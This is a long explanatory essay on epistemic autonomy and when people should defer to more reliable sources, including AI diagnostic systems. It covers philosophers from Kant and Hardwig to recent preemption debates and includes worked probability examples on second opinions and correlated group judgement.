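# Epistemic autonomy and independent human judgement as AI grows more capable

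## What independent judgement is and three ways AI could change its role

Epistemic autonomy means governing one's beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons, including reasons to trust other people. Philosophers have debated its value since at least the Enlightenment, mostly with books, priests, doctors and scientists in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) reopens the debate because it gives almost everyone access to an adviser that may be right more often than they are on almost any subject.

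A physician might think tuberculosis is the most likely cause of a patient's weeks of fever and swollen lymph nodes in the neck, while the hospital's diagnostic AI ranks lymphoma first. *The Deception of Certainty* discusses work on such disagreements by Grote and Berens, who ask how much weight the clinician should give to the algorithm's diagnosis. If she disagreed with a colleague instead, she would know how to proceed. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a review, notes that two equally experienced physicians who disagree explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's blind spots. It also reports the view that an algorithm can never adequately justify its own reasoning. A current language model will write out a rationale on request, but she would still have to decide whether to believe it.

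Suppose the system's record on patients like this one is better than hers. She can adopt its answer, keep her own, weigh the two together or order a biopsy, and each choice assumes something about what her judgement is worth. More generally, once AI answers most questions well, what do people add by thinking about them too? If their thinking adds nothing to the answers, is it still worth doing?

### Thinking for oneself and trusting others

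Independent judgement here means a conclusion that someone reaches without simply copying another source's. Deference is believing something because a source says so, without assessing the reasons for it. Independent judgement is not quite the same as autonomy, and deference is not quite the same as a lack of it. If the physician looks into how the system has performed on similar patients and accepts "lymphoma" on those grounds, she defers about the diagnosis but still governs her own belief, because she has assessed her reasons for trusting the source. If she sticks to tuberculosis on a stubborn hunch, her judgement is independent but shows very little autonomy.

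In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) distinguishes first-order questions, such as whether human activity is changing the climate, from higher-order ones, such as whom to trust about it. A person can think hard about whom to trust while deferring on the climate question itself. Matheson contrasts deliberating with merely deferring. Someone who deliberates can still depend on others for evidence, concepts and training, and Matheson borrows from the philosopher Nathan King the idea that autonomy means thinking "for ourselves, not by ourselves".

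Philosophers define epistemic autonomy in different ways, which explains some of their disagreement about its value. Matheson and Lougheed collect several definitions in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the subject. Elizabeth Fricker describes a supposed ideal thinker who takes nobody's word for anything, and thinks that a human being who tried to live that way would be paranoid or badly confused. Roberts and Wood include good sense in their definition, so an autonomous person is one who uses guidance well. Thomas Scanlon's definition falls between these, because it allows people to rely on experts without making autonomy good by definition. His autonomous person may rely on the judgement of others but must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct, and must weigh it against contrary evidence.

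The best-known call to think for oneself is Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* Kant defined immaturity as "the inability to use one's own understanding without the guidance of another". He called it self-incurred when people lack the courage to think rather than the intelligence. His examples are people who pay to be spared the effort, relying on a book for understanding, a spiritual adviser for conscience and a doctor to judge their diet. Kant also thought that people whose guardians never let them try to think for themselves become, for the time being, really incapable of it.

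Kant accepted that people must sometimes act against their own judgement. An officer on duty must obey, a citizen must pay the tax, and a clergyman must teach what his church teaches. But each must be free to publish, as a person of learning, what he thinks is wrong with the order, the tax or the doctrine. Kant is mainly defending here a public's power to correct itself. He also held that no church assembly could bind its successors to an unalterable creed, because that would stop the next age from extending and correcting its knowledge.

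Two centuries later Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, directly challenged Kant's maxim and called the ideal behind it romantic and unrealistic. He starts from the fact that people believe a great deal without having the evidence for it. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, and could imagine gathering the evidence for that belief, but not for all his beliefs. Suppose that an expert, A, has evidence for some proposition *p* and a layperson, B, has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. B's reasons show that A has done the necessary inquiry and knows what he is talking about. They do not count towards the truth of *p*, because the case for *p* is no stronger after B learns of A's research than it was before. Hardwig holds that they still justify B's belief, even if B could not carry out the inquiry or follow its results, because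 otherwise people would become less rational as their culture came to know more.

Hardwig argues that checking up on an expert does not restore a patient's independence. To rank the local cardiologists, the patient has to ask other physicians, which extends and refines his reliance on experts. He can object to what he hears, but only someone with the training can tell whether the objection is good. Hardwig concludes that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. He adds in a footnote that even a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the problem and then diagnose himself.

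Experts also rely on one another within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

Hardwig allows exceptions that matter a good deal for AI. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is giving way to peer pressure. If the best experts disagree and ranking them does not settle the question, the layperson should suspend belief if possible. If nobody can tell who the experts are, rational deference is impossible. Hardwig's argument also may not fit AI well, because his layperson trusts someone who has carried out a sustained inquiry, whereas the user of an AI system may have little to go on except its record of past answers.

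Kant and Hardwig disagree less than it seems from their slogans. Kant criticises people who could judge for themselves but won't, whereas Hardwig's layperson is unable to. They do disagree about doctors. Kant lists the doctor among the substitutes for thinking, and Hardwig lists the doctor among the people it would be irrational to second-guess.

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, offer a position between the two. They reject epistemic egoism, the family of views that give one's own faculties a standing denied to other people's, in both its extreme and its weak form. In its place they propose that autonomy has four typical features, each of which comes in degrees:

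- figuring things out oneself;
- trusting others with good reason;
- forming beliefs in a way that does not bypass one's own cognitive competences;
- believing conscientiously.

The four features include Kant's demand and Hardwig's justified trust. Bracker and van Woudenberg's test case is Agnes, who uses the writing assistant Grammarly. At nine years old she has minimal autonomy in using it, but as a professional editor she keeps a high degree of autonomy because she brings her own competences to the software. The physician with her AI system is closer to the editor, and a first-year medical student is closer to the child. They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people go on believing in their own competence while becoming dependent on the tool. Someone in that state would be a poor judge of their own autonomy.

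A person can also be more autonomous in one area of life than in another. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) treat autonomy as self-governance within a particular domain of skill. It consists of the competence to make informed judgements in that domain and values that are really one's own. In their view, a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if the programmer and the AI together write better code than the programmer once did alone. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and losing control over their values.

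In their book *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (October 2026), Carter and Levy go further and argue that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires relying on other people, tools and technology.

### Better answers, or something else

People who ask whether human judgement still matters often treat two questions as one. The instrumental question is whether a person's judgement improves the answers. The other is whether judgement is worth exercising even if it does not.

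In an example from Matheson, Luna, a nutrition student, learns the molecular formula of caffeine from her friend Cora, a chemist. Luna could try to work it out from measurements, but she would be more likely to get it wrong than to improve on Cora's answer, so for the sake of accuracy she should take Cora's word. Matheson accepts this but denies that it settles whether Luna should also think the problem through, because she can defer to Cora and still try to understand why the answer is right.

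The instrumental question covers more than the decision at hand. The physician's opinion may do nothing for today's patient and still keep her in practice for a day when the system fails, or give her colleagues a second reading to compare with the machine's. Those are also gains in accuracy, but they come later or benefit someone else. Understanding bears on both questions, since people may want it for itself and it also helps them revise a belief when new evidence comes in. But answering one question does not settle the other. A patient could think that reasoning for oneself is among the best things in life and still want the more accurate system to make the diagnosis. A hospital manager who saw no worth in reasoning for its own sake could insist that doctors keep doing it as a safeguard.

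### Three scenarios

How much either question matters depends on what AI will be able to do, and three scenarios cover most of what people expect.

In the obsolescence scenario, AI judges better than people on nearly every question, including questions whose answers are hard to check and the question of what to ask next. Two definitions from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, come close to this. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They expect AI to reach that level in 2027 unless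 there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Neither definition quite amounts to obsolescence of judgement, because an adviser can be better than a person and still make mistakes that the person would catch. In the scenario of full obsolescence, human contributions would stop helping. Physicians who overruled the system would be wrong more often than right, including in cases that a biopsy could not settle within days. People working with AI would do no better than AI alone, and research programmes that AI chose would be more fruitful than those that scientists chose.

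In the intermediate-period scenario, AI is for years or decades highly capable with ideas that people already have but adds few new ones. It mainly spreads and applies what people know (knowledge-sharing AI) and seldom finds results no person had (knowledge-creating AI). Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, described an early version of this scenario in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025. He predicted that current trends would lead to "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf had been an excellent student who could answer any question a professor might set, but by his own account he became a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thought that AI models had the same limitation. His remarks on AI's achievements describe early 2025, but the distinction between sharing and creating knowledge does not depend on them.

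In this scenario, AI would perform at or above expert level wherever the knowledge already existed, but most new concepts and lines of research would originate with people. If those people stopped working, progress would slow even though the AI was as capable as before.

In the uneven scenario, AI creates knowledge where a fast, inexpensive and reliable test can show whether an answer is right, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs or the tests that a piece of software must pass. Where no such test exists, it lags behind human experts. The evidence for this scenario would be a gap between fields that tracks how easily answers can be checked rather than how hard the problems are. AI would settle hard questions in mathematics while good historians or policy analysts still gave better answers to questions that looked easier. The physician might find the system better than human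 experts on anything that a laboratory result soon confirms, but worse at judging which of two treatments will have been the wiser choice in ten years.

Some evidence, such as a top score on an examination with known answers, is consistent with all three scenarios. The scenarios may also happen in sequence, since the uneven one could either last or lead to obsolescence.

### What counts as new

In the intermediate-period scenario, AI adds few new ideas, and "new" can mean at least three things. An idea may be new to the user, as when the physician's system names a rare disease that she has never heard of but any specialist knows. It may be a new combination of existing ideas, as when the system proposes treating that disease with an established arthritis drug and no one has thought of pairing them. Or it may be a result or concept that nobody had, as when the system identifies a cause of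 the disease that no one had described or suspected.

The distinctions draw on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) separates psychological novelty, an idea new to the person who generated it, from historical novelty, an idea no one has had before. A user who receives an idea from an AI system is in a slightly different position, because they did not generate it. Boden also distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Combination links familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration searches an accepted style of thinking for what its rules allow. Transformation changes those rules. For example, chemists who assumed organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have found the structure of benzene until Kekulé let the string close into a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

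The categories overlap. Shakespeare's image of sleep as someone mending a torn sleeve combines two familiar things, and as far as anyone knows it was also historically new. Boden grants that no sharp line divides exploration from transformation, and says that most of what professional scientists and artists do, even at their most original, is exploration. So a historically new result may still leave its field's framework unchanged, as a proof by known methods does. Much of the dispute about AI and new ideas is over which kinds of novelty should count. Wolf expected AI to soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said in advance that he would not regard it as the kind of breakthrough he meant. He meant something like inventing Go, rather than playing a brilliant move in it.

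### What judgement does

Independent judgement has other functions besides producing new ideas, and AI could take over some functions long before others. The most obvious function is correcting errors. The physician's second look helps if she catches some of the system's mistakes without introducing more of her own, which depends on how good she is and whether she and the system tend to make the same mistakes.

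Judgement also builds skill and shared knowledge. Doctors stay able to diagnose patients by doing it regularly. When many people reach conclusions separately, a community can compare them. Epistemic institutions are the bodies and practices that produce, test, teach or spread knowledge, such as schools, journals, news media and courts, and they rely on that comparison.

People also use independent judgement to check their advisers. Even someone who means to defer on everything else has to decide which sources to trust and on what subjects. Some philosophers hold that once a person has identified an epistemic authority, a source much better placed to reach the truth in some field, its verdict should replace the person's own reasons altogether. This view, called preemption, still requires the person to identify the authority first.

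People also use judgement to set their aims, by choosing which questions to pursue and what to do with the answers. Matheson counts the choice of questions as a form of autonomy separate from how people go about answering them. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project, run jointly with the University of Glasgow, notes that deferring to others about facts seems much less troubling than deferring to them about values. For example, it seems less troubling to believe that a vaccine is safe because an expert says so than to believe on the same grounds that the community's welfare should come before the individual's. The physician's patient may accept a diagnosis of lymphoma from whichever source is more reliable, but must still decide how many months of treatment a chance of recovery is worth.

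## When a more reliable source should replace your own judgement

The case for preemption started with an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An investor is deciding whether to sell some shares, and a financial expert offers him advice. All he knows about her is that she makes the right decision more often than he does. Raz argued that the investor should let her judgement replace his own entirely. If he sometimes overrules her, he will make more mistakes than she does, and he can match her record only by always following her advice.

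Raz was mainly interested in political authority, but Linda Zagzebski applied his argument to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarises her view that people should treat someone as an authority, and let that person's belief replace their own reasons, when they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out themselves. She thinks this follows from autonomy, since people who govern their own beliefs conscientiously will notice that others are sometimes better placed to find the truth. Her opponents hold the total evidence view, on which people should treat an authority's verdict as one strong reason and weigh it with their others.

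### The track-record argument

For the physician whose AI system ranks lymphoma above tuberculosis, the argument runs as follows.

1. On questions of this kind, the system is right more often than she is.
2. If she always adopts its answer, she will be right as often as it is.
3. If she lets her own opinion overturn its answer in some cases, she will be wrong in more of those cases than the system would have been.
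4. She should form her beliefs in whatever way makes her right most often.

So she should let the system's answer replace her own reasons.

Suppose that each of 1,000 patients has one of the two diseases. The system diagnoses 900 of them correctly and the physician 750, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about roughly 300 patients, and the system will be right about 225 of those. If the physician overrules it in 100 of the 300 cases, chosen without any special insight, she gains about 25 correct diagnoses and loses about 75, so the total falls from the system's 900 to about 850. The exact figures depend on the mistakes being independent, but whenever a question has only two possible answers, the more accurate of two judges must be right in most of their disagreements.

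Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks this argument for it fails. An investor who puts off the decision has in effect decided not to sell, but someone who suspends judgement about a belief avoids believing anything false. If the physician suspended judgement about the 300 disputed patients, she would hold about 25 false beliefs instead of 100. She would also hold only 675 true ones instead of 900, so whether she has done better depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to have no view. She can suspend judgement while she waits for a biopsy, but if treatment has to start tonight, putting off the decision is in effect a decision not to treat, just as the investor's delay is a decision not to sell.

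Keren also points out that a source can be more reliable than you and still be unreliable. Suppose Al knows that he would probably get a question wrong, and that Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to. This does not justify Al in believing what Sue thinks. Zagzebski concedes that superiority is not enough by itself, and Keren proposes that you also need a justified belief that the authority has good reasons for its view. Like Hardwig's case for trusting experts, this condition fits AI systems less well than it fits physicists.

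### When you know something the source does not

The premise about overturning the system's answer (number 3) is true of the physician's disagreements with the system overall, but it fails when she has information that the system lacks. For example, a patient might mention, after the nurse has completed the record, that he spent the winter looking after a brother with tuberculosis. When she knows something like that and disagrees with the system, she may be right most of the time. If so, she would get more than 900 patients right by overruling the system only in those cases.

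Some preemptionists build this limit into their view. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, sets aside the track-record argument for one he finds more promising. Sara, a school pupil, learns that Einstein denied that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too and was much better at working out what it shows. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she will end up at least slightly away from his conclusion. That departure is probably irrational, because he has already weighed the same evidence more competently.

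Grundmann sets three conditions for replacing your own judgement with an expert's. Sara must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacks, that he is relying on considerations from outside his field, or that the evidence permits more than one reasonable answer. Anything the expert has not taken into account still counts fully.

In *Epistemic Authority*, Jan Constantin and Grundmann also explain how one reason could cancel another. They argue that an authority's belief gives a layperson reason to think that someone has evaluated the layperson's evidence better than the layperson could. Grundmann compares this to learning that the lighting is misleading. Fred sees widgets that look red and believes that they are red, until a colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them. His impressions of red, however vivid, then no longer give him reason to believe that the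 widgets are red.

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, doubts that people can usually assume an expert has considered their reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet as a trainee pilot. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no explanation and took off. Bocheński followed him, but nothing in the story suggests that the instructor had thought about Bocheński's calculations.

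Jäger also reports an argument from Katherine Dormandy. Let *a* be the fact that the authority believes *p*, and let *r* be a separate reason of your own for believing it. Then *p* is more probable given both than given the authority's belief alone:

Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a*)

Preemptionists reply that if the authority relied on *r* in reaching its belief, this counts *r* twice. Jäger thinks they have not shown how. But the inequality requires that *r* remain informative about *p* once you know *a*, and preemptionists deny this for evidence that the expert has already weighed well. So the disagreement is largely about how often experts have weighed the evidence well. For the physician, the question is what was in the patient's record.

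### Corrupt communities and lost grounds

Jennifer Lackey argues that preemption would trap people in the communities that formed them. Someone whose thinking has been shaped by white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's leader is more likely to be right than they are. If the leader's word then replaces their own reasons, they have nothing left to correct it with. Jäger answers on the preemptionists' behalf that an authority must actually be better placed to know, and a racist leader is not. He admits that this doesn't help people in practice if they have picked the wrong authority.

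Lackey also asks how a preemptionist could reject an expert's absurd statement, such as a physician's advice to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski says that the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority. Grundmann objects that the patient cannot do this on the basis of their own medical opinions, because the physician's advice has already replaced them, just as Fred cannot refute his colleague by looking at the widgets again. He would allow the patient to use grounds from outside medicine, for example that other physicians disagree, that the advice contradicts itself, or that it is physically impossible to follow.

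He is not troubled that some absurd-sounding claims would get through, because many of them are true. For example, if you tied a rope tightly round the equator and lengthened it by 12 metres, it could stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, which most people find very hard to believe. Grundmann's reply handles the rope and the pills well, but it is less effective for Lackey's closed communities, where, as Jäger notes, people may find no dissenting authorities and no contradictions.

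Jäger and Dormandy object that preemption takes away people's own grounds for what they believe, even when those grounds are good. The problem is clearest when a person and the authority already agree, a case Jäger discusses in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). For example, a student might prove a theorem correctly and then hear that her professor believes it too. On a strict reading of preemption, she should now believe it only because the professor does, which seems worse than believing it because she proved it. Zagzebski says that replacing reasons does not mean ignoring them. But Jäger doubts that people can keep a reason in mind, think it a good one and still not use it. He adds that good teachers would not want their students to try, because they want them to see where their own reasoning went right or wrong.

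Keren defends preemption by arguing that to trust someone is to lower one's guard. Parents who fill the house with hidden cameras do not trust the babysitter, and someone who checks whatever a speaker says against all their other evidence does not trust the speaker. Jäger replies that this describes complete trust without showing that complete trust is rational, and that people can lower their guard partway. Keren's defence seems weaker still for software, since a hospital can rely heavily on a diagnostic system while monitoring it, and it is not obvious what the hospital would gain from a kind of trust that rules out monitoring.

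### Artificial epistemic authorities

According to a review of *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski's account allows an object or even a strategy, not only a person, to stand in for someone's own attempt to reach the truth. Whether AI qualifies is disputed. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar argument by pointing out that AI need not be an expert to be a source of authority and trust. Someone deciding whether to defer to AI needs to establish only that it is such a source.

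*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the term "artificial epistemic authorities" for AI systems that play much the same role as human authorities because they are reliable and better placed than their users. Lange grants that preemption looks especially attractive with such systems, because they do not get tired, can improve faster than a human expert and, he thinks, may have fewer conflicts of interest. (The last point seems doubtful for a commercial chatbot.) But he argues that each standard objection to preemption is stronger when the authority is a machine.

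One danger is uncritical deference. A system with an excellent record and hidden reasoning can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. They might not assume this of a human specialist, whose fallibility is easier to notice. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites some evidence of this danger from experiments by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. Preemptionists could answer that they recommend deference only to sources that are more reliable, but then users must be able to tell which sources those are.

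Lange also thinks AI can entrench people more deeply than a human community does. Algorithms may determine what people see without their noticing, and a system that shows no hesitation or self-doubt gives them few signs that something has gone wrong. To illustrate losing one's grounds, he imagines a doctor who gives up her own medical reasoning for a verdict that comes with no explanation.

That last worry applies more to an image classifier than to a current language model. The language model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, but the doctor can at least raise her objection and see whether the reply makes sense to her.

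Lange offers a rule in place of AI preemption. Users should defer by default to a recognised artificial authority, but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

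Lange presents this as a total evidence view, in which the system's output adds to the user's reasons rather than replacing them. In practice it is close to Grundmann's version of preemption. On both views, the physician should defer to the better source in ordinary cases but may use evidence that the source has missed. Grundmann excludes her other reasons, while Lange still counts them. But if she defers whenever no exception applies, it is hard to see how those reasons affect her answer. They may do more to preserve her skills than to improve the diagnosis, since Lange hopes that looking out for exceptions will keep experts from losing theirs.

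Lange thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities, so even the default applies to few of them. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect the exceptions. His best candidates are narrow medical-imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation.

### If the AI is also better at spotting exceptions

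Lange's exceptions leave a role for the physician's own judgement only if she can tell when one applies. She has to judge whether a patient falls outside the system's domain, or whether a new fact would change the diagnosis. If she accepts the track-record argument for deferring about diagnoses, she should also defer about exceptions once the system is better than she is at recognising them, which means using the system to decide whether to believe its diagnosis.

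She would first need evidence that the system is better at recognising exceptions. This may be hard to get, because exceptions are rare and often unlike earlier cases. A system might have thousands of scored diagnoses but only a handful that tested whether it could recognise a case beyond its competence.

But if the evidence exists, she has little need to apply the exception for questions outside the domain herself, because a system that reliably flags unfamiliar cases will do so better than she can.

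Bias is harder to correct. If a system underestimates the likelihood of tuberculosis because most of its training data came from countries where the disease is rare, it may also give too little weight to the suggestion that it has this bias. An outside check would help even if the checker were worse at spotting bias on average. The checker could be a person or a separately developed AI, which might do the job better unless it had learned the same bias from the same data.

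If human experts were no longer comparable to AI systems, conflict between authorities would still matter, but only when the systems disagreed with each other. Any user could notice such a disagreement and suspend judgement, but would have no way to settle which system was right.

The exception for evidence that the system has missed holds up best as AI improves, because it depends more on access than on skill. No system can weigh a conversation that nobody recorded. But if the system weighs evidence better than the physician does, she has reason to tell it what she knows about the patient's brother before she considers overruling it. Lange himself suggests asking the AI for an updated assessment. If the answer is still lymphoma, she no longer has evidence that the system hasn't considered.

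She may still have impressions that she cannot easily put into words, such as how ill the patient looked when he thought nobody was watching, though cameras and better records could capture some of that. Other evidence is directly available to only one person. In Grundmann's example, a physician concludes from a brain scan that you are not in pain when you can feel that you are. You may reject that verdict because you have a way of knowing about your pain that the physician lacks.

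*The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* argues that some qualified versions of preemption cannot explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. In the obsolescence scenario, Lange's rule would also leave very little room for rational disagreement. People who had told the system everything they knew would usually be wrong to keep disagreeing with it, and perhaps that is the correct result. In the uneven scenario, where AI lags behind experts on questions that are hard to check, an expert could often reject the system's view of whether an exception applied, and all four would still be useful.

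### What deferring leaves to the person who defers

Zagzebski's test requires people to judge for themselves that a source is more likely to be right. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) describes a tension, since laypeople must use evidence to identify an authority but then take its word. They can ask one source to recommend another, but then they have to trust the recommender. How they can establish that an AI system is reliable is itself a large question.

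They also have to frame the question. If the physician asks which of two diseases is more likely, she may get a correct answer that is useless because the patient has a third. A good system might point this out, but it would still be working from her description of the case and of what she wanted to know.

In the LessWrong post *Dangers of deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2022) argues that an opinion taken from someone else comes without the detailed content that produced it, so it cannot guide action well or be revised correctly when new evidence arrives. If a physician accepts an AI system's diagnosis of lymphoma without knowing the reasons for it, and the swollen nodes shrink after a week of antibiotics, she does not know how surprised to be. Someone who knew why the system favoured lymphoma could tell whether the change counted against it. Benson-Tilsen adds that people who expect to defer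 anyway have less reason to look for new information, so the physician may not notice that the nodes have shrunk.

An AI system that is always available weakens this argument, because the physician can report the change and ask again, though she still has to recognise that the change is worth reporting. A commenter on the post defended what they called delegating one's beliefs, arguing that it is very efficient and probably makes people more accurate, as long as they delegate to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians.

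In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Benson-Tilsen accepts, as Hardwig did, that people cannot avoid deferring on most questions. For example, he worked on decision theory in 2016 mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, was working on it. Benson-Tilsen considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but he thinks too many people followed Yudkowsky's lead, and that together they overinvested in technical research and did too little to persuade the world not to build the technology.

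The researcher Wei Dai disagreed in the comments. He thought that Yudkowsky had made obvious strategic mistakes, and that people planning to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied the strategic questions themselves. He suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic decisions but less good at making them. One reader summed up the dispute as whether people had deferred too much or to the wrong person. If Dai is right, the mistake resembles Lange's exception for questions outside the validated domain, since people extended their trust in one of Yudkowsky's skills to a related one. If Benson-Tilsen is right, the problem remains even when people choose the best available source, because everyone who relies on it will make the same mistakes. The track-record argument leaves out this problem because it covers only one person's errors at a time.

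Benson-Tilsen's remedies mostly concern how people defer. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), he recommends giving a source "stewardship, not authority", letting it manage some of your judgements while you keep the right to take them back. A person who cannot argue about virology can still say what would make them stop trusting a particular virologist, such as visible errors or fake credentials. He also recommends separating what you observed from what you were told, so that listeners know which part of an opinion is yours. For example, you might say that a chatbot prefers one vaccine to another, and that you have had both and felt fewer side effects from the one it prefers, rather than just saying that vaccine is better.

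A preemptionist can accept much of this too, since Zagzebski lets people withdraw their recognition of an authority, but this depends on people continuing to watch for reasons to withdraw it. Lange (2026), in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, suggests that patients should give a chatbot's statements only as much weight as its demonstrated reliability supports. He leaves open whether patients can keep doing this, because people who talk to a chatbot for a long time tend to treat it as a person, and their deference may drift towards something like trust.

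## What a person's judgement adds to an accurate AI

A physician who accepts her AI system's diagnosis because its record is better than hers can still form her own opinion first and write it down. The argument for preemption concerns what she should believe, and leaves open whether her opinion is useful as evidence that the system is wrong in a particular case. That depends partly on how accurate she is and partly on whether she makes the same mistakes as the system.

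### A second opinion on a yes-or-no question

Suppose an AI system and a person each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 95% of the time and the person 70%. Their errors are independent, so the person is as accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the rest. Both will be right on 665 questions, only the AI on 285, only the person on 35, and neither on 15.

When the person and the AI agree, they are right about 98% of the time. They disagree on 320 questions (32%), and the AI is right on 285 of those (89%). So the person's answer alone should never overturn the AI's.

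Disagreement between the person and the AI helps show which answers to recheck, even though the person is wrong six times as often as the AI. The AI is wrong in 11% of the disagreements and only 2% of the agreements, so 35 of its 50 errors are among the 320 disputed questions. Settling all 320 with a reliable further check, such as a laboratory test, would raise the accuracy of the final answers to 98.5%. The same number of checks on randomly chosen questions would find about 16 errors and raise accuracy to 96.6%.

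When an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a person's disagreement is still a warning sign, since the AI is about five times as likely to be wrong when the person disagrees as when they agree. But the AI makes only ten errors in 10,000 questions. The person disagrees with it about 3,000 times, and seven of those disagreements reveal an error, so finding each error takes 429 checks, compared with nine before. That much checking might be worthwhile when matching blood before a transfusion, but not for most other things.

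Now suppose that the AI is again right 95% of the time, but the person is wrong whenever the AI is, and on many other questions too. Every disagreement is then the person's mistake, so checking the disagreements finds none of the AI's errors. When the two agree, the AI is slightly less likely to be right than it is overall, at 93% rather than 95%.

| | AI right 95%, independent errors | AI right 99.9%, independent errors | AI right 95%, person wrong whenever AI is |
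|---|---|---|---|
| How often they disagree | 32% | 30% | 25% |
| AI right when they disagree | 89% | 99.8% | 100% |
| AI right when they agree | 97.8% | 99.96% | 93.3% |
| Disagreements to check per AI error found | 9 | 429 | no errors to find |

Real cases usually fall between complete independence and complete overlap, partly because some questions are harder than others for everyone. Suppose half the 1,000 questions are easy, with the AI right on 99% and the person on 85%, and half are hard, with the AI right on 91% and the person on 55%. Their overall scores are still 95% and 70%, but the person now flags 29 of the AI's 50 errors rather than 35.

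A person can also help by knowing something about a particular case that the AI does not. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no beforehand. If the person and the AI disagree, the one with better odds of being right should prevail. An AI that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, and a person who is right 70% of the time has odds of a little over 2 to 1, so the AI's answer is normally the better one. But suppose that in one case in ten the person has information that makes her right 98% of the time, or 49 to 1, while the AI is no more accurate than usual. If they disagree about one of those cases, she is right with probability 49/(49 + 19), or 72%, and should overrule the AI.

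The gain is small, however. Over 1,000 questions she would correct about five of the AI's errors and introduce about two of her own, raising accuracy from 95% to 95.3%. She would also have to know in which hundred cases she had inside information. If she mistook ordinary hunches for it, she would quickly lose the three extra correct answers.

She can accept preemption and believe whatever the system says, and still report what she would have concluded without it. But she has to reach that conclusion before she sees the system's answer. If she looks first and drops half her objections at random, the later check will find only half as many errors.

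### Groups that think separately and groups that copy

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that when many people vote on a question with two possible answers, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, provided each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

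If the 101 people all copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, because there is only one opinion. If they all copy an AI that is right 95% of the time, each person becomes far more accurate, but the majority is right 95% of the time, down from 98% when they thought separately.

This looks like a strong argument against everyone's using the same AI, but it needs almost complete independence. People read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks, so their errors overlap even without AI. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent estimates in a group. Suppose *n* people each estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

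(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, 100 people are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones. A million people are equivalent to just under 5, because the equivalent number, *m*, can never exceed 1/ρ.

The formula is for averages, but it also roughly applies to votes. A crowd of modest ability beats a good AI only if its members' errors are almost uncorrelated. If the 101 voters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the voters are equivalent to about five independent people. The majority of five such people, each right 60% of the time, is right only 68% of the time, so the voters would do much better to copy the AI. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce them to the equivalent of about 50 people, whose majority would be right about 93% of the time.

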